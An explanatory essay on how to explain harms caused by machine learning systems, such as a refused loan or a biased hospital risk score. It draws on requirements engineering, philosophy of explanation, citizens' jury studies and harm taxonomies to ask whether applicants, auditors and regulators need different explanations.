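# Explaining Machine Learning Harms to Different Audiences

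## What an explanation of a machine learning harm is

A machine learning system is software that draws its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Sometimes a system contributes to a bad effect on a person, group or institution, which is called a *harm*. The system is hardly ever the only cause, because people chose the examples and set the rules for using the output, and a person usually approves the decision.

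An explanation of a machine learning harm lets a particular person or body understand how the harm came about and what they can do about it. Much research on "explainable AI" addresses only why a model produced a given output. An organisation that confuses the two can answer a complaint truthfully without helping the complainant understand the harm.

### One loan application

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe an imaginary loan-approval system from start to finish. To complete the example, suppose an applicant has always rented her home, has changed jobs three times in four years, and has never missed a payment.

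The lender starts with data about past customers. Each record holds *features*, which are measured facts such as income, occupation and debt history, and a *label*, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict. Here the label is whether the person repaid an earlier loan. The lender chose repayment as a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for creditworthiness, which nobody can measure directly. It knows about repayment only for the people it lent to.

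Suresh and Guttag's imaginary team then trains the model. Out of 1,000 records, it might use 600 for training, 100 to compare different versions of the model, and 300 for a final test. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes until the formula's outputs match the 600 labels as closely as possible, according to the team's chosen measure of error. The team then uses the 300 test records to estimate how well the model will do on people whose records weren't used to fit it. The model can make two kinds of error: turning down someone who would have repaid, or approving someone who will not. Applicants worry about the first, while lenders may care more about the second.

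The model gives the new applicant a *score* between 0 and 1, say 0.58, that estimates how likely she is to repay. Someone at the lender has set a *threshold*, say 0.65, and the screen shows a recommendation to refuse any applicant who scores below it. A loan officer reads the recommendation and follows or overrides it. In this case the officer follows it, and the applicant gets a refusal letter.

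If she would have repaid the loan, she has suffered an *allocative harm*, the withholding of an opportunity or resource. The other broad kind is *representational harm*, the stereotyping, demeaning or erasure of a group, which can occur without anyone being denied a loan. The *setting* of a harm is who uses the system, where, for what purpose and on whom, together with the institutions around it. Here it includes the lender's policy on overrides and the company that supplied her rental history. She is the *decision subject*, the person the lender used the system's output to make a decision about. She is also one possible *audience* for an explanation. Much of the literature calls audiences "stakeholders".

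### Why the score was low, and why people like her are refused

The answer to why she scored 0.58 is in the model and her own record. It might be a ranking of the features that lowered her score, or a change that would have reversed the result. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, give a stock example of such a change: had your income been 5,000 dollars higher, you would have got the loan. They also warn that this kind of statement can mislead, because the real cause may be an interaction between credit history and debt relative to income.

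Even if the statement is accurate, the applicant learns only what would have changed the outcome. She still doesn't know whether the refusal was a mistake, whether the lender makes the same mistake about other renters, or who decided that renting should count. These are questions about the harm, and more detail about her score won't answer them.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The simplest was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features that a specialist can read directly. It had no access to sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, yet a marginalised group, which Alcarva defines by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, was approved at only 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. Among people who would repay, the marginalised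 group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. Someone could explain every score from this model correctly and still miss that difference, because it appears only when somebody compares groups.

Leaving out ethnicity does not help much if other features carry the same information. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Both kinds of record counted against the applicant here.

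Alcarva also tested a neural network, a more flexible kind of model. It ranked borrowers better than the logistic regression (0.792 against 0.734, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the approval ratio fell to 0.58. When Alcarva gave some training records more weight than others to offset the imbalance, the ratio rose to 0.85 and the accuracy measure dropped by only 1.1 points. These results come from one lender's data, and the loss of accuracy may be larger elsewhere. Still, if a lender could have narrowed the gap with so little loss of accuracy and did not, the lender's decision is part of why the harm happened.

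Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that shows why facts about one person are not enough to explain an outcome. A teacher announces that exactly one student in the class will get an A. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. Her good work does not fully explain the grade, since several others may have written thoughtful finals too. She got it because her final was the best and because the teacher had allowed only one A. Similarly, the refused applicant's score of 0.58 explains her refusal only together with a threshold of 0.65, which somebody chose with the lender's losses in mind.

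Sometimes the cause of a harm is the label a model was trained to predict. Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is a system that US hospitals used to select patients for additional care. It predicted each patient's future health costs as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Black patients cost on average 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had poorer access to care. The system therefore gave them lower risk scores, and they had to be considerably sicker to get the same help. A standard model explanation would probably have listed past costs among the most important features. This would have been true, but it would have hidden the problem, which was the decision to treat cost as need in a health system that spends unequally.

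Smart and Kasirzadeh call an account of this second type "socio-structural". They concede that it is not always useful and that many practitioners lack the training to produce it. Such an account can also leave out what the applicant needs. If the lender told her only about decades of unequal access to housing, it would explain something real, but she still would not know how to get her application looked at again.

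Some refusals never pass through the model. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The office alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions and had never tested them for unequal effects on different groups. One feature was the average default rate at the applicant's college or university. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) quotes the allegation that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A separate "knockout rule" automatically rejected applicants based on immigration status. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports the attorney general's claim that underwriters, the staff who assess applications, often bypassed the models without clear standards or documentation. The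 office's settlement document also states that the company's refusal notices were inaccurate and non-specific.

These are allegations, and a settlement is not a court's finding. But a company that worked this way could not explain a refusal until it knew whether a fixed rule, a model or a member of staff had produced it. If the knockout rule rejected someone, explaining the score would not explain the refusal.

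The cause of a harm also determines its remedy. Suresh and Guttag compare two hypothetical teams whose models both perform worse for women. One model detects heart attacks and misses too many in women, and the other rates job candidates. Both teams collect more records of women. The first model improves because it had seen too few cases. The second does not change because its labels were ratings by human assessors, and the added ratings reflected the same prejudice. "The model performs worse for women" correctly describes both cases, but as an explanation of the harm it would have led the second team to the wrong remedy.

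### Two definitions and their slots

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system has to do, has produced the most usable definitions of explainability. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed that people who demand explainability often leave unclear what they mean. They proposed a fill-in-the-blanks sentence, which Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) quote in full in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* Paraphrased, it says that system S must be explainable to target group G, in context C, with respect to aspect Y of X, where X is the thing that needs explaining.

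In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) thought earlier work left open exactly what one has to explain. After reviewing 229 papers and holding a workshop with philosophers and psychologists, they proposed a fuller definition. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, exactly when information from some explainer E enables A to understand X in C.

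In plain words, the slots are the system, the audience, the setting, the aspect explained and the explainer. "Context" is slightly narrower than "setting". Chazette and colleagues use it to mean the interaction of a person, a task, a system and an environment, with influences such as time pressure and the stakes. The explainer is explicit only in the later formula, and it need not be a machine. The extended article *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) gives the example of a physician who interprets a diagnostic system's findings for a patient, although it focuses on systems that explain themselves directly to the user. A loan officer can likewise interpret a lending system's output for an applicant.

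Under both definitions, something counts as an explanation only if the recipient understands it, so sending a letter the recipient cannot follow does not count. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, add that an explanation must also carry correct information, and that merely feeling one has understood is not enough. In their example, a car's navigation system directs the car off the motorway because of an accident. The message log contains the reason and is enough for an engineer, but the average driver needs a symbol on the map.

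*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes including correctness and a goal in the definition of an explanation, which would then consist of "provably correct" information that measurably adds to someone's understanding. This is arguably too strict for harms. It may be possible to prove what a model computed, but it is hardly possible to prove why a lender chose its threshold, and Leue and colleagues acknowledge that models of a system's surroundings involve idealisation. They also separate the situation in which something happened from the situation in which someone explains it. This distinction fits harms well, because people nearly always ask about a harm afterwards and somewhere else, and often ask someone who was not involved.

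The definitions need some adjustment to fit harms. Chazette and colleagues list the aspects that the literature proposes to explain: the system in general, its reasoning, inner logic, internals, intention, behaviour, decision, performance and knowledge. These are all properties of the system, and the list omits its effect on people and the institutions that use it. The 2022 article makes room for these because it lets whoever applies the definition set the boundary of the system. For a harm, the sensible boundary includes the lender's whole procedure. With that boundary, the same refusal fills the slots in two quite different ways.

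| Slot | Refused applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The lending procedure, including the loan officer | The same procedure, plus the training records and labels |
| Audience | A decision subject without technical training | A specialist who checks lenders for unfair refusals |
| Setting | At home with the letter, and limited time to object | Months later, with access to thousands of past applications |
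| Aspect explained | Why the lender refused her, whether its facts about her are right, who can reconsider | Why the lender refuses creditworthy renters more often than others, which choice caused this, who approved it |
| Explainer | The loan officer or a complaints team | The developers and risk managers, with their documentation |

The auditor's column would overwhelm most applicants, and an auditor would learn almost nothing from the applicant's column. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) similarly note that the output developers want for debugging a model is less useful to someone who needs to challenge a decision. They add that advocacy groups, which support such people, are likely to care more about a model's overall limitations than about one result. An applicant who takes her refusal to an advocacy group may therefore soon have the same questions as an auditor.

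### From a need to a requirement

An *explanation need* is something a person wants or has to understand about a system or its effects. Bohlender and Köhl trace it to a lack of understanding, and conclude that no single explanation covers a whole system; each explains some aspect of it to some group. The applicant's need might be to know why they were turned down when they have never missed a payment. A need stated this way gives no criteria for building or checking an explanation.

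An *explanation requirement* turns the need into a testable statement of what someone must explain, to whom and when. For example, a requirement might say that within ten days of refusing a loan, the lender must tell the applicant which recorded facts counted most against her, where each fact came from and how she can ask for a review. The wording must be clear enough that at least eight in ten trial readers can correctly say what to do next. These numbers are illustrative, but without some such numbers nobody can tell whether the lender has complied.

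Some needs never become requirements. The applicant may want to know why her neighbour got a loan on the same salary, but an explanation would reveal the neighbour's private information. Chazette and colleagues catalogue 57 qualities that explainability can affect. They list privacy as one it can help or hurt, and trade secrets as one it only hurts.

Someone responding to a complaint has to classify the harm in its setting, trace its source, identify the audiences, establish what the law requires, find out what each audience needs, choose the content and test the explanation. Doing this for several audiences is worth the effort only if their needs differ.

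## Whether one explanation can serve everyone

Philosophers of science have argued that people's explanation needs must differ. On this view, an explanation is the answer to a why-question, and the meaning of a why-question depends on more than its wording. People affected by the same harm can use the same words to ask different questions, so one answer will leave some of them without an explanation. Philosophical analysis can support these claims about explanations and questions, but only evidence about people can show how much their questions differ.

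### The same words, different questions

The account comes from *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980), which uses the example "Why is this conductor warped?" The question's *topic* is the statement the questioner accepts and wants a reason for, that the conductor is warped. Its *contrast* is the alternative the questioner has in mind. The questioner may be asking why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. The *relevance relation* is the sort of reason that would count as an answer. The questioner may want the events that led to the warping, or the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field, that let those events cause it. Someone else may want to know what function a warped conductor serves in the power station.

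Van Fraassen writes the question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X is the set of alternatives, including P, and R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X.

The refused loan applicant, the loan officer and the developer can all ask "Why did the lender refuse her?" about the same decision and still want different explanations. The applicant, who rents and has changed jobs often, believes her payment record earned her approval, and she wants a reason she can dispute or act on. The officer may be comparing her with the previous applicant, who had a similar salary and got a loan. The developer sees a score below the threshold and wants to know which features account for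 the shortfall. "Renting and frequent job changes together pulled the score under the threshold" is a good answer for the developer, but it is the wrong kind of reason for the applicant if she wants to know who decided that renting should count.

A contrast also determines what to leave out. In his 1986 paper *Causal Explanation*, Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. He went because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would equally have helped cause a visit to any of the other places. Similarly, the lender's wish to avoid losses contributed to both the applicant's refusal and her neighbour's approval, so it does not explain why the neighbour did better. But it is central to the answer if someone asks why the threshold is 0.65 rather than 0.55.

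Some why-questions need correcting before anyone can answer them. Van Fraassen holds that a why-question arises only if accepted theory and facts imply that what it asks about is true and that the alternatives are false. "Why did the algorithm reject me?" has no true answer if a fixed rule rejected the applicant instead, as the Massachusetts attorney general alleged happened in some refusals at Earnest Operations. The parties may also start from different background beliefs. An auditor may ask why a lender turns away creditworthy renters more often than creditworthy owners, and the lender may deny that it does. They then need evidence that the harm occurred before they can usefully discuss its causes.

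Van Fraassen is less confident about how to rank competing answers, but one of his tests applies to harms. A university admits women at a lower rate than men. Within each department the rates are about the same, and the gap arises because women tend to apply to departments that admit a smaller share of applicants. Janet applied to study history, and the university rejected her. By this test, "she applied in history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know her department, knowing her sex doesn't help us predict her chances. That answer may satisfy Janet, but it does little to help a regulator who wants to know why the departments that women choose admit so few applicants.

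### What the listener already knows

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers because they know different things. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson, who worked for years in asbestos manufacturing, has lung cancer. Someone who knows about his job but has never heard that asbestos is dangerous needs to be told that it causes lung cancer. A doctor who already knows this needs to be told where he worked.

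Halpern and Pearl turn this into a formal definition. They start with a causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each one from the others and from background factors. A complete setting of the background factors is a *context*. The listener's knowledge is the set K of contexts that she considers possible. A fact X = x then explains an outcome, relative to K, under four conditions:

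1. The outcome occurs in every context in K, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
2. In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous.
4. X = x is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other, so the listener thinks it possible but does not yet know it.

Roughly, a fact is a sufficient cause of an outcome if both hold and there is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome would hold if the fact were kept but not if it were changed.

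Suppose the lender refuses an application if the score is below the threshold, or if a fixed rule rejects it because no database confirms the address. The applicant receives a refusal letter with no reasons, so as far as she knows, her score was low, the address rule applied, or both. For her, "your score was below the threshold" explains the refusal because it meets all four conditions. She accepts that the lender refused her. In every case she considers possible where the score was low, it was a sufficient cause, since it would have led to refusal even without the address rule. The statement includes nothing unnecessary, and she considers it possible that her score was fine, which satisfies condition 4. The loan officer, however, saw the score on the screen and knows that the address rule did not apply. Only one context remains possible for the officer, so condition 4 fails and the same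 statement explains nothing to the officer.

The false explanation "No database confirmed your address" also passes the same four conditions for the applicant, because the basic definition refers only to what the listener considers possible. Halpern and Pearl note that a requirement of truth is easy to add, and anyone who explains a harm has to add it. Otherwise a lender could meet the definition with any plausible excuse that the applicant cannot check.

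In its general form the definition lets an explanation include information about how causes work as well as particular facts. The applicant knows that she rents and changes jobs, but she doesn't know that the model marks down people who do both. The developer knows that about the model and has never seen her file. Each of them is missing what the other has. (Read strictly, even the general definition requires the factual part to be new to the listener, so it fits the applicant, and the person who knows about Mr Johansson's job, only loosely.)

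A statement can be true, causal and new to the listener and still explain very little. Halpern and Pearl give the example of oxygen in a forest fire. They measure a fact's *explanatory power* by the probability, before the listener learned of the outcome, that the fact would bring it about. Suppose the lender refuses a fifth of all applicants. "A computer system assessed your application" is true of every applicant, so its power cannot exceed 0.2. If renting and frequent job changes lead to refusal in seven cases out of ten, a statement that cites them has a power of 0.7.

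More powerful explanations tend to be more specific, and so less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to resolve this tension. The right balance probably depends on the audience. An investigator can work with a specific hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong, but an applicant who bases an appeal on one could lose.

### Whether anything can count as relevant

If the questioner's interests settle what is relevant, it isn't obvious what rules out a bad explanation. In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Salmon and Kitcher (1997, first published 1987) argue that nothing in van Fraassen's theory does, because he puts no formal restriction on the relevance relation, so someone can take any two true statements and define a relation under which one explains the other. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) describe their example in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. The question is why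 John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets at the time then counts as an explanation of his death.

A more ordinary version of this could easily happen after a harm. A lender might decide that only facts about the applicant are relevant to a refusal. It would then leave its threshold and its choice of label out of every explanation, and still consider the explanations complete by its own standard.

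Lloyd and Anderson reply that Salmon and Kitcher misread the theory, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen filters relevance twice. He first uses accepted science to exclude irrelevant factors, since on his view "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". He then selects from the remaining factors according to the questioner's interests. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response to the question about Kennedy is to reject it rather than rank the answers. The lender's facts about the applicant pass the scientific filter. The problem with the lender's policy is that the person who asks should choose among the relevant facts, and the lender has chosen for her.

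According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this reply leaves a rather thin theory, on which a scientific explanation is whatever uses current science and a kind of relevance that current science approves. Such a theory doesn't help when scientists agree on the facts but disagree about whether those facts explain anything. In a dispute about harm, for example, two experts may agree on every fact about the hospital system that predicted costs, but disagree about whether unequal access to care or the designers' choice of label explains Black patients' low risk scores. A defender of van Fraassen can answer that nobody has a stricter theory that works.

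Van Fraassen's critics have a stronger case against his bolder claim, that a listener's interests can reverse the direction of an explanation. In his story, a French chevalier explains the length of a tower's shadow by the tower's height. A maid explains the height by the shadow, because the chevalier had vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. But as Salmon and Kitcher pointed out, the chevalier built the tower high because he wanted a long shadow, and the shadow itself caused nothing. The causes are the same in both accounts, and only the question has changed, from one about the shadow to one about the builder's plan.

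The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the dispute to separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that people's interests help determine which question they ask, which is compatible with even the most traditional theory of explanation. The second, which is much more controversial, is that their interests also determine whether a given fact answers a fully specified question. The case for addressing audiences separately depends only on the first. If an applicant and a regulator ask the same question, the same facts answer it for both, though one may already know some of them.

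### One history, several selections

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, each with causes of its own. One person says the cause was the tyre, another says drink, and a third blames the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks these people need not disagree about the history. They differ over which part matters most for their purpose, which may be the part that is easiest to remedy or the most blameworthy. Other parts, such as the birth of the driver's grandmother, also belong to the history, though they interest nobody.

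Lewis concludes that explanation has no special theory of audiences. Telling someone why a car crashed can succeed or fail in the same ways as telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. This counts against writing different explanations for different people only in that nobody is entitled to a private version of the facts. Every explainer still has to select, because the whole history of an event is far too large for anyone to know or convey. Several of the failures Lewis lists depend on the recipient: the information may be stale, address questions the recipient did not have, be too jumbled for the recipient to take in, or leave an old misconception uncorrected.

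Misconceptions are likely after a harm, when people have had time to form their own theories. Lewis imagines someone who suspects the CIA is behind every current event. If the CIA had no part in this one, a good explanation includes that fact, even if the person hopes to hear otherwise, because it answers the question they care about. A loan applicant may likewise believe that the loan officer disliked her. If the officer only followed the recommendation on the screen, the applicant needs to know that, although a developer would never think to ask about it.

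Explanations for different audiences should all draw on one account of what happened, including what remains unknown. Each audience gets a selection from that account. The selections may differ in length, vocabulary and emphasis, but they must not contradict one another. For example, a regulator who compares the letter sent to an applicant with the technical file should find nothing in the letter that the file shows to be false.

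The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a more ambitious version of such a core, which he called the ideal explanatory text. As Lloyd and Anderson describe it, a statement explains an event to the extent that it would reduce our uncertainty about what the text contains. They argue that an account based on this text is equivalent in practice to van Fraassen's, because people who follow either would accept the same requests for explanation, give the same explanations and judge them by the same standards. If so, an organisation can explain a harm without choosing between the two accounts.

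However, the core is less neutral than it may sound, because somebody decides what goes into it. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, an explanation can include only the variables inside a causal model, not background factors. They describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube can cause this, and also that the picture sometimes vanishes for no known reason. The blank screen has no complete explanation until somebody names the mysterious cause and gives it its own variable in the model. Halpern and Pearl compare this to inventing gods to account for strange events, so naming a cause achieves little by itself.

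But a company giving its own account of a harm is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat its own choices as fixed background. A lender that treats its threshold this way can never cite the threshold as a cause, and the same is true of its label and its policy on overrides. Whoever compiles the core explanation therefore has to know who will ask questions and about what before deciding what to record.

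### What people say they want

The argument so far shows that needs can differ. The most detailed evidence on whether they do concerns differences between settings. It comes from two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry and reported in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert witnesses and deliberate before they vote. Each of these juries had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England, and excluded anyone with substantial prior knowledge of the subject.

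The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and making a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. For each use, they chose between three systems. System A was an expert system that was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It was as accurate as human experts, and people could know which variables mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning, the technique behind large neural networks. It was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation. The jurors also rated how important it was for the individual to receive an explanation.

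| Use of AI | Chose A (full explanation) | Chose B (partial) | Chose C (none, most accurate) | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

The same 36 people voted each time, so differences between audiences cannot account for the swing. Their reasons suggest that they were thinking about what a person could do with an explanation. A kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match, which one juror compared to winning the lottery, where nobody cares what order the balls came up in. A rejected job applicant can use feedback to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in health, and many did not believe that a job has a single best candidate for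 a more accurate system to find.

The witnesses may account for part of the difference. Van der Veer and colleagues note that in the health scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone such a system had assessed. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to force a choice between accuracy and explanation. In practice, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so getting an explanation doesn't always mean giving up accuracy.

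Location made little difference in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, recruitment, Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. Both juries heard the same witnesses and saw the same materials, so a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about the exact percentages from groups of 18.

A more serious difficulty in applying the result to harms is that the jurors were choosing systems for future use, and nothing had yet gone wrong. One juror said that an explanation of a kidney decision is "only relevant for cases that go wrong", when someone launches an enquiry. Another asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis. The low demand for explanations in the health scenarios is therefore poor evidence that patients already harmed by a system would want little explanation.

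The survey study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title by a different method. Participants considered five applications of AI, each in four versions, and used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability. This study, too, measured what people say they prefer and imposed the trade-off on them, by telling them in the instructions that a more accurate AI is often less explainable.

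The evidence that *audiences* differ is weaker. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians, 88 per cent of whom preferred explainable AI, and Van der Veer and colleagues contrast them with their own jurors. But the physicians, unlike the jurors, did not have to give up accuracy for explainability, so the two groups answered different questions. A real difference would not be surprising, because patients already rely on someone else's judgement, while a physician may have to account for a decision that a machine suggested.

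Sporsem and colleagues report that one study in farming found correlations between the detail people need in an explanation and their age, experience of technology and confidence with digital systems. They don't give the size or direction of these correlations, so readers can't tell whether older farmers tend to want more or less detail. Nor can a correlation establish what any particular farmer wants. Experts do not necessarily want technical detail. In Sporsem and colleagues' own study of cerebral palsy in infants, clinicians mostly wanted to check predictions against their own assessments.

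People in the same line of work can disagree too. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to work out explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature while thinking aloud. The participants understood "explanation" differently depending on their background and role, and some of their requirements were vague or conflicting. These findings are preliminary and come from one company, and the participants were engineers and researchers, not people affected by the feature. Still, the findings suggest that "technical staff" may be too broad to count as one audience.

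Researchers have also given scenarios to 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people ordinarily explain things. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) describe this earlier work of theirs in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, but they report only the method, so the paper does not show whether the answers varied by role. Their worked example illustrates how they might. A rover patrols a store of radioactive waste. Its operator asks why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and the answer is an obstacle on the route. To check that the rover will obey a safety rule, a nuclear inspector asks why it can't go to a waypoint beside a storage drum. Luckcuck and colleagues add that an emergency may call for less detail, because reading takes time that people could spend averting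 the danger.

Some preferences seem to be widely shared, which limits how much explanations need to vary between audiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments by Lombrozo (2010) in which subjects preferred explanations based on relationships that continue to hold as circumstances change. Lien and Cheng (2000) found that when an effect E has one candidate cause, people prefer the description C of that cause that makes the most difference to the probability of the effect, measured as Pr(E | C) − Pr(E | not C). Suppose a lender refuses 25 per cent of renters and 12 per cent of everyone else, a difference of 13 percentage points. If it refuses 40 per cent of renters with frequent job changes and 10 per cent of all other applicants, the difference is 30 points. Lien and Cheng's evidence suggests that most readers, whether applicants or auditors, would find the second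 description the better explanation.

The juries, the slider study, the physicians' survey and the nuclear scenarios all recorded what people said they preferred. None of them measured whether people understood a decision better or acted more wisely after an explanation written for them, and an explanation people prefer won't necessarily have either effect. Sporsem and colleagues cite a review by Tim Miller, which found that when a system recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it, the explanation often has little effect on what people decide. Some accept wrong recommendations because they trust the machine too much, and others dismiss correct ones.

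To test directly whether audiences need separate explanations, researchers could give members of each audience a common version and a tailored version, then count how many could correctly say what had happened and what they could do about it. If the common version did as well as the tailored one in every group, one document would be enough.

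## Classifying the harm in the setting where it occurred

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry wanted explanations far more for some uses of AI than for others, although nothing had gone wrong in any of those uses. The setting matters even more after a harm, because the same error can briefly annoy one person and put another in a cell overnight. Whoever has to explain a harm should therefore write down the setting, classify the harm, and then look for its cause.

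### Writing down the setting

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called context specification. They designed it for organisations deciding whether to adopt an AI system, but an investigator needs much the same record after a harm.

A team first collects information about the people involved, the system's purpose and other likely uses, the pressures on staff, the existing documents and logs, and the rules that apply. It then asks people what matters to them in this setting and groups their answers under named *constructs*, which are observable properties or outcomes. The team works out how the system might cause each outcome and what evidence would show that it had. The result is a short document called a Context Brief.

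Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that needs controllers in 20 regions. It plans to use a tool that ranks applicants, with a chatbot that human resources staff can question about the applicants. The worry "Is the tool shifting liability to our frontline workers?" becomes the construct "accountability", and the worry that staff rely on the tool so much that they lose their own skills becomes "over-reliance". The Context Brief records that staff may accept, override or escalate a ranking, that they handle many applications in little time, and that they have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. It also lists open questions, such as how often staff override the tool and whether anyone records the overrides.

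The most useful entry for explaining a harm is the *linking mechanism*, a description of how the system's behaviour leads to an outcome once people are using it. The rail operator's tool may influence staff through its scores and through the order in which it lists applications. If it ranks a good candidate 80th and staff stop reading after the 40th application, an explanation of her score alone would leave out that nobody opened her application.

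Holmes and colleagues suggest that a language model can help search policies and logs, but they expect informal workarounds and time pressure to emerge only from talking to staff. They also warn that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. The rail operator is hypothetical, so the example shows what a brief looks like but not whether a busy organisation could produce a good one.

After a harm, the brief can be shorter, but it should at least record what the system was for, who used it, whom it could affect, and what normally happened when it made an error. It should also describe what staff were actually doing at the time, since people under investigation have a reason to describe the official procedure instead.

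### What kind of harm it was, and who bore it

The most widely usable list of types of harm comes from *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. It identifies five types, including the established categories of representational and allocative harm.

| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
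| Representational | Inputs or outputs that reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | Withheld information, opportunities or resources | A recruitment tool puts men's résumés first |
| Quality-of-service | A system that works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
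| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to someone's control, health or privacy | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his former partner's car |
| Societal | Damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Election interference, wrongful arrest |

The list helps an investigator find harms that a complainant has not mentioned. A woman may complain only that a speech recogniser wastes her time because it fails on her accent. If the recogniser also processed her video job application, she may have been rejected because of its errors, which is an allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues found more than one kind of harm in about 80 per cent of the articles they coded, so an investigator should record every kind that applies.

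They define allocative harm as something that happens to historically marginalised groups, and quality-of-service harm as worse performance for particular groups. Under a strict reading, a one-off error that denies somebody a loan is neither. For handling complaints, it makes more sense to call any wrongly withheld loan an allocative harm, and to record separately whether the lender treats similar people the same way.

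The person harmed is often not the user. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, in which school students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so safeguards or explanations aimed at its users could not have reached them. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists more possible victims, including dead people, communities, public institutions, animals and ecosystems. Most complaints will not need the whole list, but checking it can help identify victims other than the person who complained.

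### How much of the surroundings the harm involves

A harm may come from a faulty output alone, or it may also depend on how people responded and on the institutions around them. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) distinguish three layers. The *capability* layer covers what a system and its technical parts do. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people use the system. The *systemic impact* layer covers the system's effects on larger structures such as a hospital, an economy or the natural environment.

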